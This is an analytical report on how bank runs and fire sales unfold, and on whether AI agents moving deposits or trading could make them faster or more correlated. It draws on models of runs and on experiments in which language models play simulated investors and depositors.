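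The year-end accounts support Levine's view. SVB's cash and bonds were worth about $116bn at market prices. Withdrawals over the two days would have reached at least $142bn, and SVB had already pledged some of the bonds as collateral for other loans. The Fed would have had to lend SVB $26bn or more overnight against SVB's loans to businesses, which take much longer to value than bonds. A later cut-off might therefore have given SVB another day, which could have been enough to reach the weekend if Friday's withdrawals had been smaller.

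Other banks' experience suggests that access to central bank money is necessary but may not be enough. Signature had no collateral approved in advance when it turned to the Fed, according to Bank Director's *Who's Afraid of the Discount Window?* (2024). First Republic borrowed $109bn in all but still failed in May.

The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, from the same review of SVB's failure, records that before the run, the Fed's analysts had identified the bank's bond losses and reliance on large deposits but had not considered that deposits might leave very quickly. Staff used SVB as an example in a briefing to the Fed's governors on 14 February. The authorities promised to protect SVB's depositors on Sunday evening, more than three days after the run began.

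### The gilt crisis of September 2022

Time to exhaustion also applies to funds that borrow, although price moves rather than depositors' withdrawals use up their cash. In 2022 many British pension schemes invested through liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrowed to buy gilts so that the schemes' assets would rise and fall in line with the pensions they owed. When gilt yields rise, gilt prices fall, and an LDI fund has to find more cash or sell gilts.

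Suppose a fund holds £300m of long-dated gilts, bought with £100m from pension schemes and £200m of borrowing. If each percentage-point rise in yields cuts the gilts' value by about a fifth, or £60m, a rise of roughly 1.7 points wipes out the schemes' stake. If yields rise by half a point a day, that takes a little over three days. The schemes may have plenty of other assets, but if their trustees need a week to approve a transfer and sell some of them, the fund has to sell gilts before the money arrives.

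Something close to this happened after the British government announced large unfunded tax cuts on Friday 23 September 2022. Yields on 30-year gilts rose by more than a percentage point in a few days, and sales by LDI funds pushed them up further. Jon Cunliffe, then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, later told Parliament's Treasury Committee that fund managers had warned the Bank on Tuesday evening that several funds would probably have to start winding up the next morning.

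The Bank worked overnight. Late on Wednesday morning it announced that it would buy long-dated gilts, and it started buying that afternoon. The Treasury agreed to cover any losses. Yields on 30-year gilts fell by about a percentage point that day. The Bank had offered to buy up to £65bn over thirteen trading days but bought £19.3bn in total.

The Bank responded about fifteen hours after the managers' warning, and the gilt market was closed for most of that time. It could act without getting private firms to share the cost, which had been the slowest part of the rescues described earlier. It also had more time because the fire sale took days to build. In the flash crash of May 2010, share prices fell and recovered within minutes, too quickly for any central bank to design a purchase programme.

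### Agents that move deposits

People decided to withdraw their deposits from SVB, and the LDI funds sold because of their borrowing and the terms of their contracts. AI agents did not cause any of these runs, but the concern is that in future runs they could remove some of the delay that remained even in 2023.

Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned of bank runs lasting minutes in a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026, *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026). He said deposits could move automatically if another bank pays more interest or the depositor's own bank shows signs of strain, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the warning covers both legitimate and unauthorised agents.

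The same Reuters report mentions that 87% of the contacts the Fed surveyed for its latest *Financial Stability Report* named AI as a salient risk. The worries Reuters reported from the survey were cyberattacks, complicated financing of AI companies and a fall in share prices if AI earnings disappoint, so the figure is weak evidence about bank runs.

Barr's two triggers could work in opposite directions. Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024), in *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, used records of payments between banks to identify 22 American banks that suffered runs in March 2023, far more than the two that failed that month. The others survived by borrowing and then raising their deposit rates. An agent that looks only for the best rate might send money to such a bank, while one that treats an unusually high rate as a sign of distress would withdraw it. Regulators should ask firms which signals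 their deposit-moving agents use, because the number of agents alone doesn't show which way the money would go.

A small share of deposits could be enough to change the result of the earlier calculation. If people withdraw $1bn an hour from the hypothetical bank, they will have taken $11bn by the time the loan arrives, leaving $4bn. If AI agents also control a little over $4bn, about 4% of the bank's deposits, and move all of it in the first hour, the bank runs out of cash before the loan arrives.

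Those deposits would probably belong to companies. The run on Signature consisted of only 1,600 withdrawals, averaging $11.6m, and Cipriani and her colleagues found that large depositors drove the runs across all 22 banks. The inertia that Crosman reported may well keep consumers' deposits in place, but a few hundred corporate treasurers with well-connected software could matter more than millions of savers.

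Simon Johnson, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went further than Barr. He told a congressional hearing that once AI systems spot a weakness, it will be "seconds, not minutes" before deposits leave, according to Citizen Portal's summary, *Lawmakers and experts warn agentic AI could accelerate bank runs*. Agents could certainly decide in seconds, but the money can leave only as fast as the bank and the payment system process the orders. A planner should measure those limits before accepting a forecast of either seconds or minutes.

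### Payments at any hour

Closed payment systems help officials overnight as well as at weekends. Suppose customers start withdrawing $1.5bn an hour from the hypothetical bank at 10am, and the authorities need eleven hours to arrange a loan. If customers can make payments at any hour, the bank's $15bn runs out at 8pm, an hour before the loan is ready. But if large payments stop at 6pm and resume at 8am, customers can withdraw only $12bn on the first day, and the cash lasts until 10am the next day. Officials finish arranging the loan at 9pm and can send the money as soon as the payment system reopens.

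Depositors outside the euro area are also increasingly able to move money at any hour. The Federal Reserve opened FedNow, an instant payment service that never closes, in July 2023, and has since raised its limit to $10m per payment. Britain's Faster Payments system also runs around the clock, with a limit of £1m per payment. The main systems for very large transfers still close, so the biggest depositors are partly limited by those systems' opening hours.

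Central banks therefore need to operate during roughly the same hours that depositors can move their money. Otherwise, deposits can leave a bank at midnight when the central bank can't accept collateral until morning. Scott and Kortje recommend longer opening hours for the systems that transfer collateral to the Fed, and eventually instant transfers.

### Rumours, social media and AI

The Federal Reserve's review concluded that social media appeared to have fuelled the run on SVB. Cookson, Fox, Gil-Bazo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, using Twitter posts. Banks that people had already discussed heavily on Twitter had larger share price falls during the run, even after the researchers allowed for bond losses and uninsured deposits. Hour by hour, heavier discussion of a bank preceded further falls in its share price. Posts by members of the start-up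 community, many of whom were probably depositors, had a stronger effect.

This is good evidence that online discussion spread the alarm, but share prices are an imperfect measure of a run. Cipriani and her colleagues found that many more banks had large share price falls than lost deposits on the scale of a run. The posts about SVB also concerned real bond losses, which a denial could not have removed.

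False rumours can move depositors too. In May 2019 messages on WhatsApp claimed that Metro Bank, a British lender, was about to fail, and customers queued at branches in west London to empty their safe deposit boxes. The bank survived. A language model could now produce thousands of versions of such messages, with invented documents and a copy of the chief executive's voice.

In 2025, Say No to Disinfo, a British research company, and Fenimore Harper, a communications firm, showed British bank customers AI-generated posts suggesting that their money was unsafe. About a third said they were extremely likely to move money as a result, and a further 27% said somewhat likely. The researchers estimated that £10 of social media advertising could shift as much as £1m of deposits.

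That last estimate deserves little weight because it rests on what survey respondents said they would do after seeing the posts. They had no money at stake, and no bank was replying to the claims. Many people who say they would move their savings never do. The survey does show that such posts can be convincing and that producing and promoting them costs very little.

On 22 May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently AI-generated, spread on Twitter. American share prices dipped by about 0.3% and recovered within minutes, after officials denied the story. A bank might find it harder to convince people that a story is false, because outsiders can't check its cash the way they can check whether a building is on fire.

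Agents could shorten the time between a rumour and a withdrawal. A treasurer who sees an alarming post may ring the bank or wait for a newspaper to confirm it. An agent with permission to act on signs of strain might treat fifty copies of the same false post as fifty separate warnings and move the money before anybody at the company has read one. No documented bank run has started this way. A bank can check for this risk with little effort by asking the suppliers of such agents which sources the agents use and whether they need confirmation from an official source.

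### What slows money down

Several ordinary features of banking slow a run, though most were introduced for other reasons. AI agents would weaken some of them much more than others.

A limit on the size of each payment mainly slows people rather than software. A depositor with $1.3bn, the average among SVB's ten largest, would need 130 instant payments of $10m to empty the account. A treasurer might give up and wait for the large-payment system to open, but software could send all 130 in a few minutes. A limit on the total a customer can send in a day restricts both, so it is the more useful figure for planners to collect. Banks can set daily limits in advance for particular customers, but large companies may refuse a low limit because they need to pay wages and suppliers.

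Cut-off times restrain people and software equally. They can also delay help, as they did for SVB, and a published cut-off may encourage depositors to rush to withdraw before it.

Deposit insurance probably helped to slow the run on Washington Mutual, where it covered 74% of deposits. An AI agent that understands the insurance limit should leave insured money where it is, and could make runs less likely by spreading a company's cash across banks before trouble starts. At the American limit of $250,000 per depositor at each bank, insuring $10m would take 40 banks, which is tedious for a person but easy for software. A poorly designed agent might withdraw insured money anyway, so banks should be wary of assuming that insured deposits will stay put just because they did in the past.

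Identity checks add delay when a customer opens an account at a new bank, which can take a company days. They add almost no delay for a company that already has accounts at three banks, as many large depositors do. A newer problem is that a bank may be unable to verify that an agent is acting for its customer. Large banks had this problem with agents they found in retail accounts, according to EconoTimes. Barr wants banks to confirm the customer's consent to each action and to place technical limits on what agents can do, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. Asking customers to approve each large transfer would restore some of the hesitation that agents remove, at least until customers start approving every request without reading it.

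Since October 2024, British rules have let banks delay a payment by up to 72 hours beyond the usual deadline if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A bank can't lawfully use that power just because it is short of cash. If customers suspected it of doing so, the delays would probably lead more of them to try to withdraw their money.

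## Judging what AI adds to a run

Money can leave a bank quickly at any hour, whether or not its customers use AI. To judge what AI adds, a planner also needs to know whether it would make investors run who would otherwise have stayed. Danielsson and Uthemann study this with a small mathematical model in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024; published in the *Journal of Financial Stability* in 2025). The model contains no data from real banks, but it separates three effects that are easy to confuse. AI may give investors more accurate information, give them all the same information, or help them get out faster. In the model, only speed clearly makes a run more likely, and that result depends on assumptions a planner can check.

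### The model without AI

Many small investors choose at the same time whether to run or stay. The system's strength, θ, is a number between 0 and 1. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who run exceeds θ, so a system with a strength of 0.7 can withstand a run by 70% of them.

An investor who runs receives a guaranteed payoff, c. An investor who stays receives a larger payoff, b, if there is no crisis, and nothing if there is. Suppose selling a bond today raises £50, while keeping it brings in £100 unless there is a crisis. Then c/b is 0.5, and staying is worthwhile only if the chance of avoiding a crisis is at least 50%.

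That chance depends on what everyone else does. If all investors knew that the strength was exactly 0.7, two outcomes would be possible. They would all stay and collect £100 if each expected the others to stay, but they would all run and cause the crisis they feared if each expected the others to run. Economists call each outcome an equilibrium, because no investor could do better by acting differently alone. A planner can't use a model with two equilibria to predict which one will occur.

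This ambiguity disappears if each investor sees the system's strength, θ, with a small error of their own, as in a global game, a type of model that Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced in 1993. An investor whose reading falls exactly on the line between running and staying doesn't know whether most other investors have higher or lower readings, so she treats every share of runners from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The chance that the share stays below θ is then θ. She is indifferent when θ × £100 = £50, which puts the line at 0.5.

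This line is the run threshold, θ*, and in general θ* = c/b. Investors run if the system's strength is below the threshold and stay if it is above, so a higher threshold means a more fragile system.

The small bank from the start of this account gets into trouble once customers withdraw £65m of its £90m of deposits, so its strength is about 0.72. A depositor with £100 gets £100 by leaving. Suppose staying pays £104 with interest if the bank survives and £80 if it fails. Compared with the worst case of £80, leaving is worth £20 more and staying is worth up to £24 more, so c/b is 20/24, or 0.83. This threshold is above the bank's strength, so depositors run even though the bank's loans are sound. They need to be 83% sure that the bank will survive before they stay, because they earn so little by waiting. For an insured depositor, who gains nothing by leaving, the ratio falls to zero.

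### More accurate private information

An AI system that reads a bank's accounts well could reduce the error in each investor's reading. This wouldn't move the run threshold, which doesn't depend on the size of the error. But it would change how many investors run when the bank's strength is close to the threshold. The table uses a c/b of 0.5 and assumes that errors are spread evenly across their range.

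| System's strength | Share who run if readings are off by up to 0.1 | Share who run if readings are off by up to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.55 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.45 | 75% | 100% |
| 0.40 | 100% | 100% |

Both columns show a crisis in the same two rows. With accurate readings, though, either all investors run or none do. The system with a strength of 0.55 no longer needlessly loses a quarter of its investors, which is a benefit, but supervisors lose a warning. A bank that survives losing a quarter of its deposits gets urgent attention, while one that has lost none may not, even if its strength has fallen almost to the threshold.

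In *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?*, Sákovics and Steiner (2012) extended the global game to groups of investors with different payoffs and found that a better-informed group has no extra influence on the outcome. A group has more influence if it controls more money, or if it has less to gain from the system's survival and so responds less to what others do. In this model, a hedge fund with an unusually good AI analyst might save itself, but its better analysis would not make a run more likely.

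### Shared information and similar models

The single threshold depends on investors having separate, uncertain readings of the system's strength. If their AI systems read the same data through the same model, they all get the same reading, and each can work out that the others have it too. The two equilibria then return. For example, if c/b is 0.5, a system of strength 0.7 would be safe with separate readings but can now suffer a run if everyone expects one. A system of strength 0.3 would have failed but can now survive if everyone expects the others to stay.

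Shared information makes the outcome harder to predict, and could make it better or worse. Something outside the model has to tip investors towards running or staying, such as a headline, a large sale or the usual recommendation of a popular AI product. Sharing can matter even when only some investors have the same information. Dahleh, Tahbaz-Salehi and colleagues showed that the possible equilibria of such a coordination game are highly sensitive to how players share information locally. A supervisor would therefore need to know which firms rely on the same source, as well as how many do.

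Danielsson and Uthemann give several reasons to expect AI systems to resemble one another. The most advanced models cost so much to build that most firms have to buy from a handful of suppliers. Firms copy the systems that do best. Even competing systems learn from similar data, and their developers all train them to make a profit. Danielsson names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek as the main suppliers of models, and Bloomberg, LSEG and S&P as the main suppliers of financial data. Firms can download some models and run them on their own computers, but Danielsson doubts this adds much variety because those models learned from much the same data.

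Officials have the same worry. Barr's November speech covered traders who use a small group of AI models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes. Constantin (2026) reported in *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* that Breeden gave a similar warning in June. She said price swings could become larger if many trading agents responded to events in the same way at once, and that regulators might need new rules for them.

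AI systems could also come to act together without sharing a supplier. If one bank's system withdraws money from a market, prices move, and other systems may treat the move as news and withdraw too. Systems that keep learning would also learn from each other's responses. The firms would exchange no messages for an investigator to find. Danielsson points out that no human designed this channel between the systems and that supervisors may be unable to observe it.

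History offers some support for the idea that similar strategies can worsen a crisis. In August 2007 several investment funds that used the same computerised strategies sold together, and each fund's sales added to the others' losses. This happened without advanced AI. People can act just as alike, as Silicon Valley Bank's depositors did. Danielsson's view that humans are more varied than AI, and therefore steadier, may hold for the financial system as a whole but did not hold for that bank's customers.

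Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, show mathematically why shared models are hard to insure against. Suppose 100 banks each use an AI agent to manage their cash, and each agent has a 1% chance of wrongly withdrawing money on a given day. If the mistakes are independent, one agent a day goes wrong on average, and the chance of ten going wrong on the same day is less than one in a million. If all 100 agents run on one model and the fault lies in the model, the average is the same, but no agent goes wrong on 99 days out of 100 and all of them withdraw at once on the other day. Adding another 100 banks that use the same model doesn't reduce the danger.

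Nagaraj and Lee also find that agents with no common fault can create this kind of common risk if they copy one another more when markets are under stress. Their numbers are illustrative, and they describe fitting the theory to real markets as the main unsolved problem. The calculation shows why similarity matters, but a planner still has to find out how similar the systems are.

Companies that use the same AI model may still act differently, because they can give it different goals, data and permissions. A pension fund with no debts due for ten years might tell its agent to buy when prices fall, while a hedge fund with a loan due tomorrow tells its agent to sell. Danielsson and Uthemann expect a common view of risk to push even investors this different towards similar decisions. This is a judgement about how firms will behave, and the European Central Bank's experiment gives some reason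 to doubt it, because the language models it tested behaved in varied ways.

If many firms follow one model closely, a run could be worse than the basic theory suggests. Sákovics and Steiner assume that every investor is small, but they cite earlier research in which one large trader strongly influenced many small ones. Two hundred companies that act on the same recommendation within a minute may look to everyone else like one very large depositor withdrawing its money.

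### Speed

In the model so far, everyone who tries to run gets out. In practice a seller may find that the buyers have gone, and a depositor may miss the bank's cut-off time. Danielsson and Uthemann write p for the chance that a human's run succeeds, and assume that an AI system's run always succeeds because it moves first. If μ is the share of investors who use AI, the run threshold becomes:

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

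The part in square brackets is the share of investors who would get out if everyone tried. Suppose again that c/b is 0.5 and that 60% of human attempts succeed.

| Share of investors using AI (μ) | Share who get out if everyone runs | Run threshold (θ*) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.30 |
| Half | 80% | 0.40 |
| All | 100% | 0.50 |

Without AI, no more than 60% of investors can get out, so an investor on the dividing line thinks the share who leave is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 60%. A system with a strength of 0.30 then has a 50% chance of surviving, which is just enough to make her indifferent between staying and leaving. When everyone uses AI, the share who leave could be anything up to 100%, so the system needs a strength of 0.50 to have the same chance.

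A system with a strength of 0.35 is therefore safe if nobody uses AI but suffers a run if half of investors do, even though its assets are the same. A system with a strength of 0.60 is safe in every row of the table. The rise from 0.30 to 0.50 would make crises two-thirds more likely only if every level of strength were equally common. AI would make a large difference if many banks had strengths between 0.30 and 0.50, but almost none if nearly all were stronger than 0.50. An authority would have to estimate how strong its own banks are before using the table to make a forecast.

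Whether the small bank is vulnerable depends on how much of its deposits AI manages. With its c/b of 0.83 and the same 60% chance for human depositors, the threshold is 0.50 without AI, 0.67 when AI systems manage half of the deposits, and 0.83 when they manage all. The bank's strength is 0.72, so it becomes vulnerable once AI manages about two-thirds of its deposits. Nobody has measured p for a real bank, so the two-thirds figure is useful for comparing cases but not as a warning level.

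### What the speed result leaves out

The formula has no time variable, so a run that takes five minutes has the same threshold as one that takes five days if the same share of investors would get out. It comes from Sákovics and Steiner, who used it to study partial deposit freezes, such as the one in Argentina in 2001–02, when courts let some people withdraw money while others could not. In their version, a regulator chooses each group's chance of withdrawing. Danielsson and Uthemann use the same term for the advantage of being fast. That is a reasonable interpretation, but they assume the link between speed and success rather than derive it.

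The assumption is doubtful when there is a limit on how much money can leave in total. Suppose a fund has enough cash to repay 60% of its investors today and can't raise more until tomorrow. If half of its investors use AI, they get out first, leaving enough cash to repay one in five of the others. If all of them use AI, 60% get out and 40% do not, the same as if none did. The threshold stays at 0.30 throughout. Speed determines who is repaid in this case, but it makes the fund more fragile only if faster investors can take out more money in total.

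No central bank responds in the model either. A real central bank could lend the small bank enough to repay everyone, which would raise the bank's strength to 1, and no threshold can exceed 1. The formula can't show whether the loan would arrive in time. It also neither supports nor contradicts Danielsson and Uthemann's separate argument that AI systems will withdraw early if they expect help to be slow.

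The result also isn't specific to AI. The algebra would be the same if μ stood for the share of depositors with a mobile banking app, or the share of brokers with a telegraph in 1866. The more that earlier technology has already sped up withdrawals, the less AI can add. If 95% of human attempts already succeed, replacing every person with an AI system raises the threshold only from 0.475 to 0.50. Large companies that can send electronic payments at any hour may already be close to that success rate. AI would then matter mainly because their treasurers would take less time to decide. The formula captures that effect only if slow decisions now cause some of them to miss their chance to withdraw.

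Danielsson and Uthemann's best-known claim, that crises which took days or weeks will take minutes or hours, is a forecast. It doesn't follow from their model, in which investors all decide once, at the same moment, and no time passes. The forecast may still be right, and an authority can test it for one bank by asking how much the twenty largest depositors could withdraw in an hour if they all gave the order at once. If the amount is the same for people and for software, the only remaining difference is how long people take to give the order.

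### How AI could steady markets

The same theory gives reasons to welcome AI. When a shock hits, a firm makes a mistake if it runs and there is no crisis, or if it stays and there is one. Firms that judge the shock correctly would make fewer needless withdrawals, as the system with a strength of 0.55 showed. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that if AI systems collectively decide to stay, they will absorb the shock quickly, in effect doing the authorities' job.

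AI systems could also buy when prices fall. The hedge fund described earlier held £100m of bonds, £90m of it bought with borrowed money, and a 2% fall in price forced it to sell £18m. Suppose the price began to fall only because another fund needed cash, and not because of any problem with the bonds. A human investor might take an hour to work this out, but an AI system might do it in seconds and buy while the price was down only 1%. If that stopped the fall, the hedge fund would have to sell £9m of bonds instead of £18m, which would put less pressure on the next fund.

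This benefit depends on the buyers having spare cash and permission to use it, and both tend to be scarce in a crisis. It also depends on AI systems judging the situation correctly. Many early signs of a crisis are false alarms, and Danielsson warns that systems set to act on weaker evidence could all leave too early and at the same time. Many firms would choose that setting. A company with $10m above the insurance limit loses perhaps a day's interest if it moves the money needlessly, but might lose millions if it stays too long, so even a very accurate system would advise it to leave on a modest suspicion.

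### Calmer days and worse crises

Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to reduce volatility, the size of ordinary price movements, while making extreme events worse. Danielsson bases this on what he calls the "one day out of a thousand" problem. On 999 days, a bank tries to make as much profit as it can within its limits, and it can do so by buying underpriced assets, which steadies the market. On the remaining day, it cares most about survival and will sell at almost any price. An AI system that serves the bank well would do both, and it would sell faster than any person could.

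The usual measures could become misleading if AI made ordinary days calmer but the worst days worse. Suppose, using invented figures, that a market moves up or down by 1% on 999 days and falls by 8% on the thousandth. After firms adopt AI, it moves by 0.7% on ordinary days and falls by 15% on the worst one. Volatility, measured by the standard deviation, drops from 1.03% to 0.85%, although the worst day is almost twice as bad. A fund that had borrowed nine-tenths of the value of its assets would survive the 8% fall with a fifth of its investors' money left, provided it could avoid selling, but after the 15% fall it would owe more than it owned.

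Lower volatility could also encourage more borrowing, because lenders often base their limits on how much prices have moved recently. The fund might be allowed to borrow more just as the worst possible day was becoming worse. Danielsson and Uthemann fear that central banks would also miss the danger, because the indicators they watch would improve and might lead them to conclude that AI was making the system safer.

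The model supports part of this prediction. Accurate information makes runs all-or-nothing, which resembles a market with few small disturbances and some very large ones. But the model has no prices, and better information alone doesn't make crises more frequent. The claim that the worst days will get worse relies on speed and on similar systems selling together, so the doubts about both also apply to it.

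AI's effect on runs will be hard to check against experience. Danielsson puts the frequency of crises at about one in 43 years. Ten quiet years after firms adopt AI would be consistent with AI having either steadied markets or made the next crisis worse. Until that crisis comes, supervisors can learn more from how much firms have borrowed and how many of them would receive the same advice from their AI systems when markets are under stress.

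## What experiments with AI investors and depositors show

Because real crises are rare, researchers have started to test AI systems in simulated ones. In one experiment, language models almost never followed the crowd, while in another they brought down a viable bank three times out of four. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers set up each test.

### Leaving a sound fund or bank too early

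In *Ex Machina*, the European Central Bank experiment mentioned earlier, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues compared two kinds of AI system in the same game. The game simulates a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom can redeem their shares early. An investor who redeems receives 1, and one who stays receives up to twice the fund's strength, θ. The fund must sell 1.25 of assets for every 1 it pays out, and the investors who stay bear that cost. At a strength of 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody else redeems, 1.00 if 20 others do and 0.79 if all 29 others do. Whatever the others do, an investor should redeem if the fund's strength is below 0.5 and stay if it is above about 0.77. In between, the best choice depends on what she expects the others to do.

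Half of the experiment used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error without being given the rules. Each program kept a score for each action in each situation. After trying an action, it changed that action's score to 90% of the old score plus 10% of the payoff. It usually picked the action with the higher score but sometimes picked at random to gain experience. Random picks became rarer over the 500,000 rounds of training and made up less than 1% of picks by the end.

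When the fund's return was certain, the Q-learning programs coordinated well. They all redeemed when strength was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. In a second version of the experiment, θ was the chance that the fund would pay out at all, so investors who stayed would sometimes get nothing. The average payoff was the same as before, and in theory behaviour should not have changed. But the programs now redeemed at strengths up to about 0.85, where staying was the better choice whatever the others did.

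The cause is the hot stove effect, which Denrell and March named in 2001 after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove lid will avoid cold ones too. Suppose the fund's strength is 0.8 and everyone stays. Staying then pays 2 four times out of five and nothing otherwise, so a well-trained program gives it a score of about 1.6, against 1 for redeeming. Five failures in a row cut the score to 0.94. The chance of such a streak is only about one in 3,000, but it becomes likely over many thousands of rounds. The program then switches to redeeming, which always pays 1. One success at staying could raise the score back above 1, but late in training the program hardly ever tries it. Each program that switches also lowers the payoff for those that stay.

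The effect weakened when losses were smaller. When investors who stayed got back 0.75 instead of nothing after a failure, with the average return unchanged, the programs stopped redeeming in cases where staying was clearly better. Making the programs learn more slowly only delayed the problem. A firm that trains a trading system this way could therefore check how often the training included large losses and whether the system kept testing its conclusions afterwards. No trading system has operated through thousands of real fund failures, so the designers of its simulated training largely determine how readily it will redeem.

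For the other half of the experiment, the researchers gave the same description of the game to 30 separate copies of R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The chance of getting nothing barely affected the copies' choices, because they compared average payoffs. But at strengths between 0.5 and 0.77, some redeemed and others stayed. They calculated the break-even number of redemptions almost perfectly, but in their written reasoning they assumed different things about the other investors. Some expected everyone to settle on staying, while others gave each investor a 50% chance of leaving or planned for the worst case.

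The copies agreed much better when each received its own slightly inaccurate reading of the fund's strength. All of them then reasoned that investors would redeem if their reading fell below a threshold, as the theory in the previous section predicts. Some named that theory in their reasoning, so they may have recognised a textbook problem. Anand and colleagues got similar results when they reworded the shared-figure version of the game in everyday language, but they didn't reword the version with private readings. Even so, an authority shouldn't assume that publishing one exact figure about a bank will make AI investors agree on what to do.

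Language models did far worse in a bank run that lasted several rounds. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulated a bank with 15 depositors, who held 15 units in total. A depositor who withdraws gets back 1 per unit, and one who stays for all 12 rounds gets 1.114 if the bank survives. The bank has little cash and must sell assets at a discount to pay withdrawals, so it becomes insolvent once depositors have withdrawn about 8.5 units. In the terms used earlier, its strength is about 0.57.

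The researchers tested seven models in September 2026, including two from OpenAI, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and several Chinese models. They ran five simulations with each model, using it for every depositor. The bank failed in 77% of the 35 simulations. It failed every time with four of the models and never with DeepSeek's.

The researchers deliberately chose figures that put the bank near its tipping point, so that failure rate is not a forecast. The instructions also reminded depositors that heavy withdrawals might be a sign of risk. Failure was more likely, too, because depositors didn't choose to stay or leave. Each stated a probability of withdrawing in each round, and the software then drew the outcome at random. Even low probabilities add up over the rounds. If all 15 depositors say 10% every time, about 72% of them will have tried to leave by the end, more than enough to make the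 bank fail. With average luck, the bank survives only if they say less than about 7%.

The results also varied with the type of run. In a second simulation, eight lenders decided whether to renew loans to a borrower whose assets would start to pay out in the fourth round. The borrower defaulted in 83% of trials, usually before that round. With DeepSeek's model, the borrower defaulted in all five trials, even though the bank in the earlier simulation had survived all five. A supervisor therefore couldn't certify from one test that a model is unlikely to join a run.

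### Following other investors

Traders herd when they ignore their private information and copy the trades of others. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) repeated Cipriani and Guarino's (2009) herding experiment, replacing the original 32 finance professionals with language models. The traders deal in an asset that starts at a price of 50 and will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing.

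In the simpler version of the experiment, the price already reflects what earlier trades reveal, so traders do best by following their own signals. The models did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. The professionals herded about 5% of the time, and the models never did.

In the harder version, herding is sometimes profitable. Traders know that news about the asset has arrived, but the dealer who sets the price thinks this is unlikely and so adjusts it too slowly. The table shows the results, including those from a repeat in which the researchers gave the models extra guidance on maximising profit.

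| | Finance professionals | Models with the original instructions | Models with guidance on maximising profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Herded | 6% | 0% | 47% |
| Situations in which herding would have paid | 40% | 37% | 82% |

The models' independence in the middle column was partly a mistake. In one session, the earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated that the asset would be worth 30 after a bad signal and decided to sell in that case. It had ignored the earlier trades, which made the asset about 11.5 times as likely to be worth 100 as to be worth nothing. A bad signal would have reduced those odds to about 5 to 1, for an expected value of 83. That was above the price, so the profitable choice was to buy whatever the signal.

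With the extra guidance, the models' average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15. A firm that uses language models to trade has a strong incentive to give them similar guidance, so the right-hand column may reflect commercial systems better than the middle one does. Newer models might also notice the earlier trades without help. Such herding can make prices more accurate when the earlier traders were well informed, but Hansen and Lee note that it can also speed up price movements that later reverse.

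The averages in the table combine four models released in 2024 and 2025, which behaved quite differently. In the simpler version, Meta's Llama 3 followed its own signal 98% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 37%. The models were also sensitive to details that should not matter. When the researchers used green for good news and red for bad, the models followed their signals 99% of the time. Swapping the colours cut this to 51%, and in a quarter of decisions the models bought on bad news or sold on good news.

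Depositors can also copy one another after reading messages. Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, used a small language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to stand in for human depositors in March 2023. They simulated three banks, based on Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a safer regional bank, with 50 depositors each. Depositors saw their bank's condition, the previous round's withdrawals and posts from other depositors in a network modelled on Twitter data. In the one full run the researchers describe in detail, Silicon Valley Bank failed after losing 30% of its deposits and First Republic after losing 40%. The regional bank lost 6% and survived.

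The simulated banks failed in the same order as the real ones, but the researchers had built much of that order into the simulation. They scripted the rise in Silicon Valley Bank's risk and set the bank to close after smaller withdrawals than any other. They also told the simulated depositors that they were more likely to withdraw if others in their network were worried.

The comparisons between simulations are more informative. The researchers ran each of several set-ups 20 times. First Republic failed once when only the connections among each bank's own depositors were active, four times when only the connections between the two banks' depositors were active, and 13 times when both were active. A supervisor who tested each type of connection separately could miss most of the risk of failure.

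About a third of insured depositors withdrew in the detailed run, compared with four-fifths of uninsured ones. One run with a small model is weak evidence, but it supports the earlier advice not to assume that software will leave insured deposits in place.

### Acting alike

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how similar AI systems from different companies are, a question the previous section left open. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, they gave seven language models 64 trading situations, each with a different gap between an asset's price and its true value. They then removed the part of each model's trading that this gap explained and compared what was left. If two models buy more than the gap explains in the same situations, they share a tendency that will not cancel out when both trade in the same market.

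More capable pairs of models shared more of these tendencies. A pair's average score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning explained 58% of the variation in how closely its leftover trades matched. Adding traders would not remove the shared part, as in Nagaraj and Lee's example of agents with a common fault. The variance of the leftover trades, a measure of their size, was 0.021 for a typical model, and averaging over any number of these models could not reduce it below 0.010.

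Whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference to how alike they acted. If this is right, Danielsson's worry about a handful of suppliers is too narrow, because firms could buy from different suppliers and still end up with systems that act alike. But the evidence is thin. The seven models make 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent. The models came from four companies, with no more than two from each, so only about three pairs shared a supplier. Most of the models were also small and cheap.

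These results and those of Anand and colleagues, whose copies of a single model could not agree, can both be true. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers from each model before comparing them, which removes much of the variation between answers. Language models may lean the same way on average while individual copies differ, especially when a decision is close. In that case, the shared leaning is the main concern for a bank with 1,000 customers who use AI agents, because the individual differences will largely cancel out. If three customers hold most of the deposits, the individual differences matter too.

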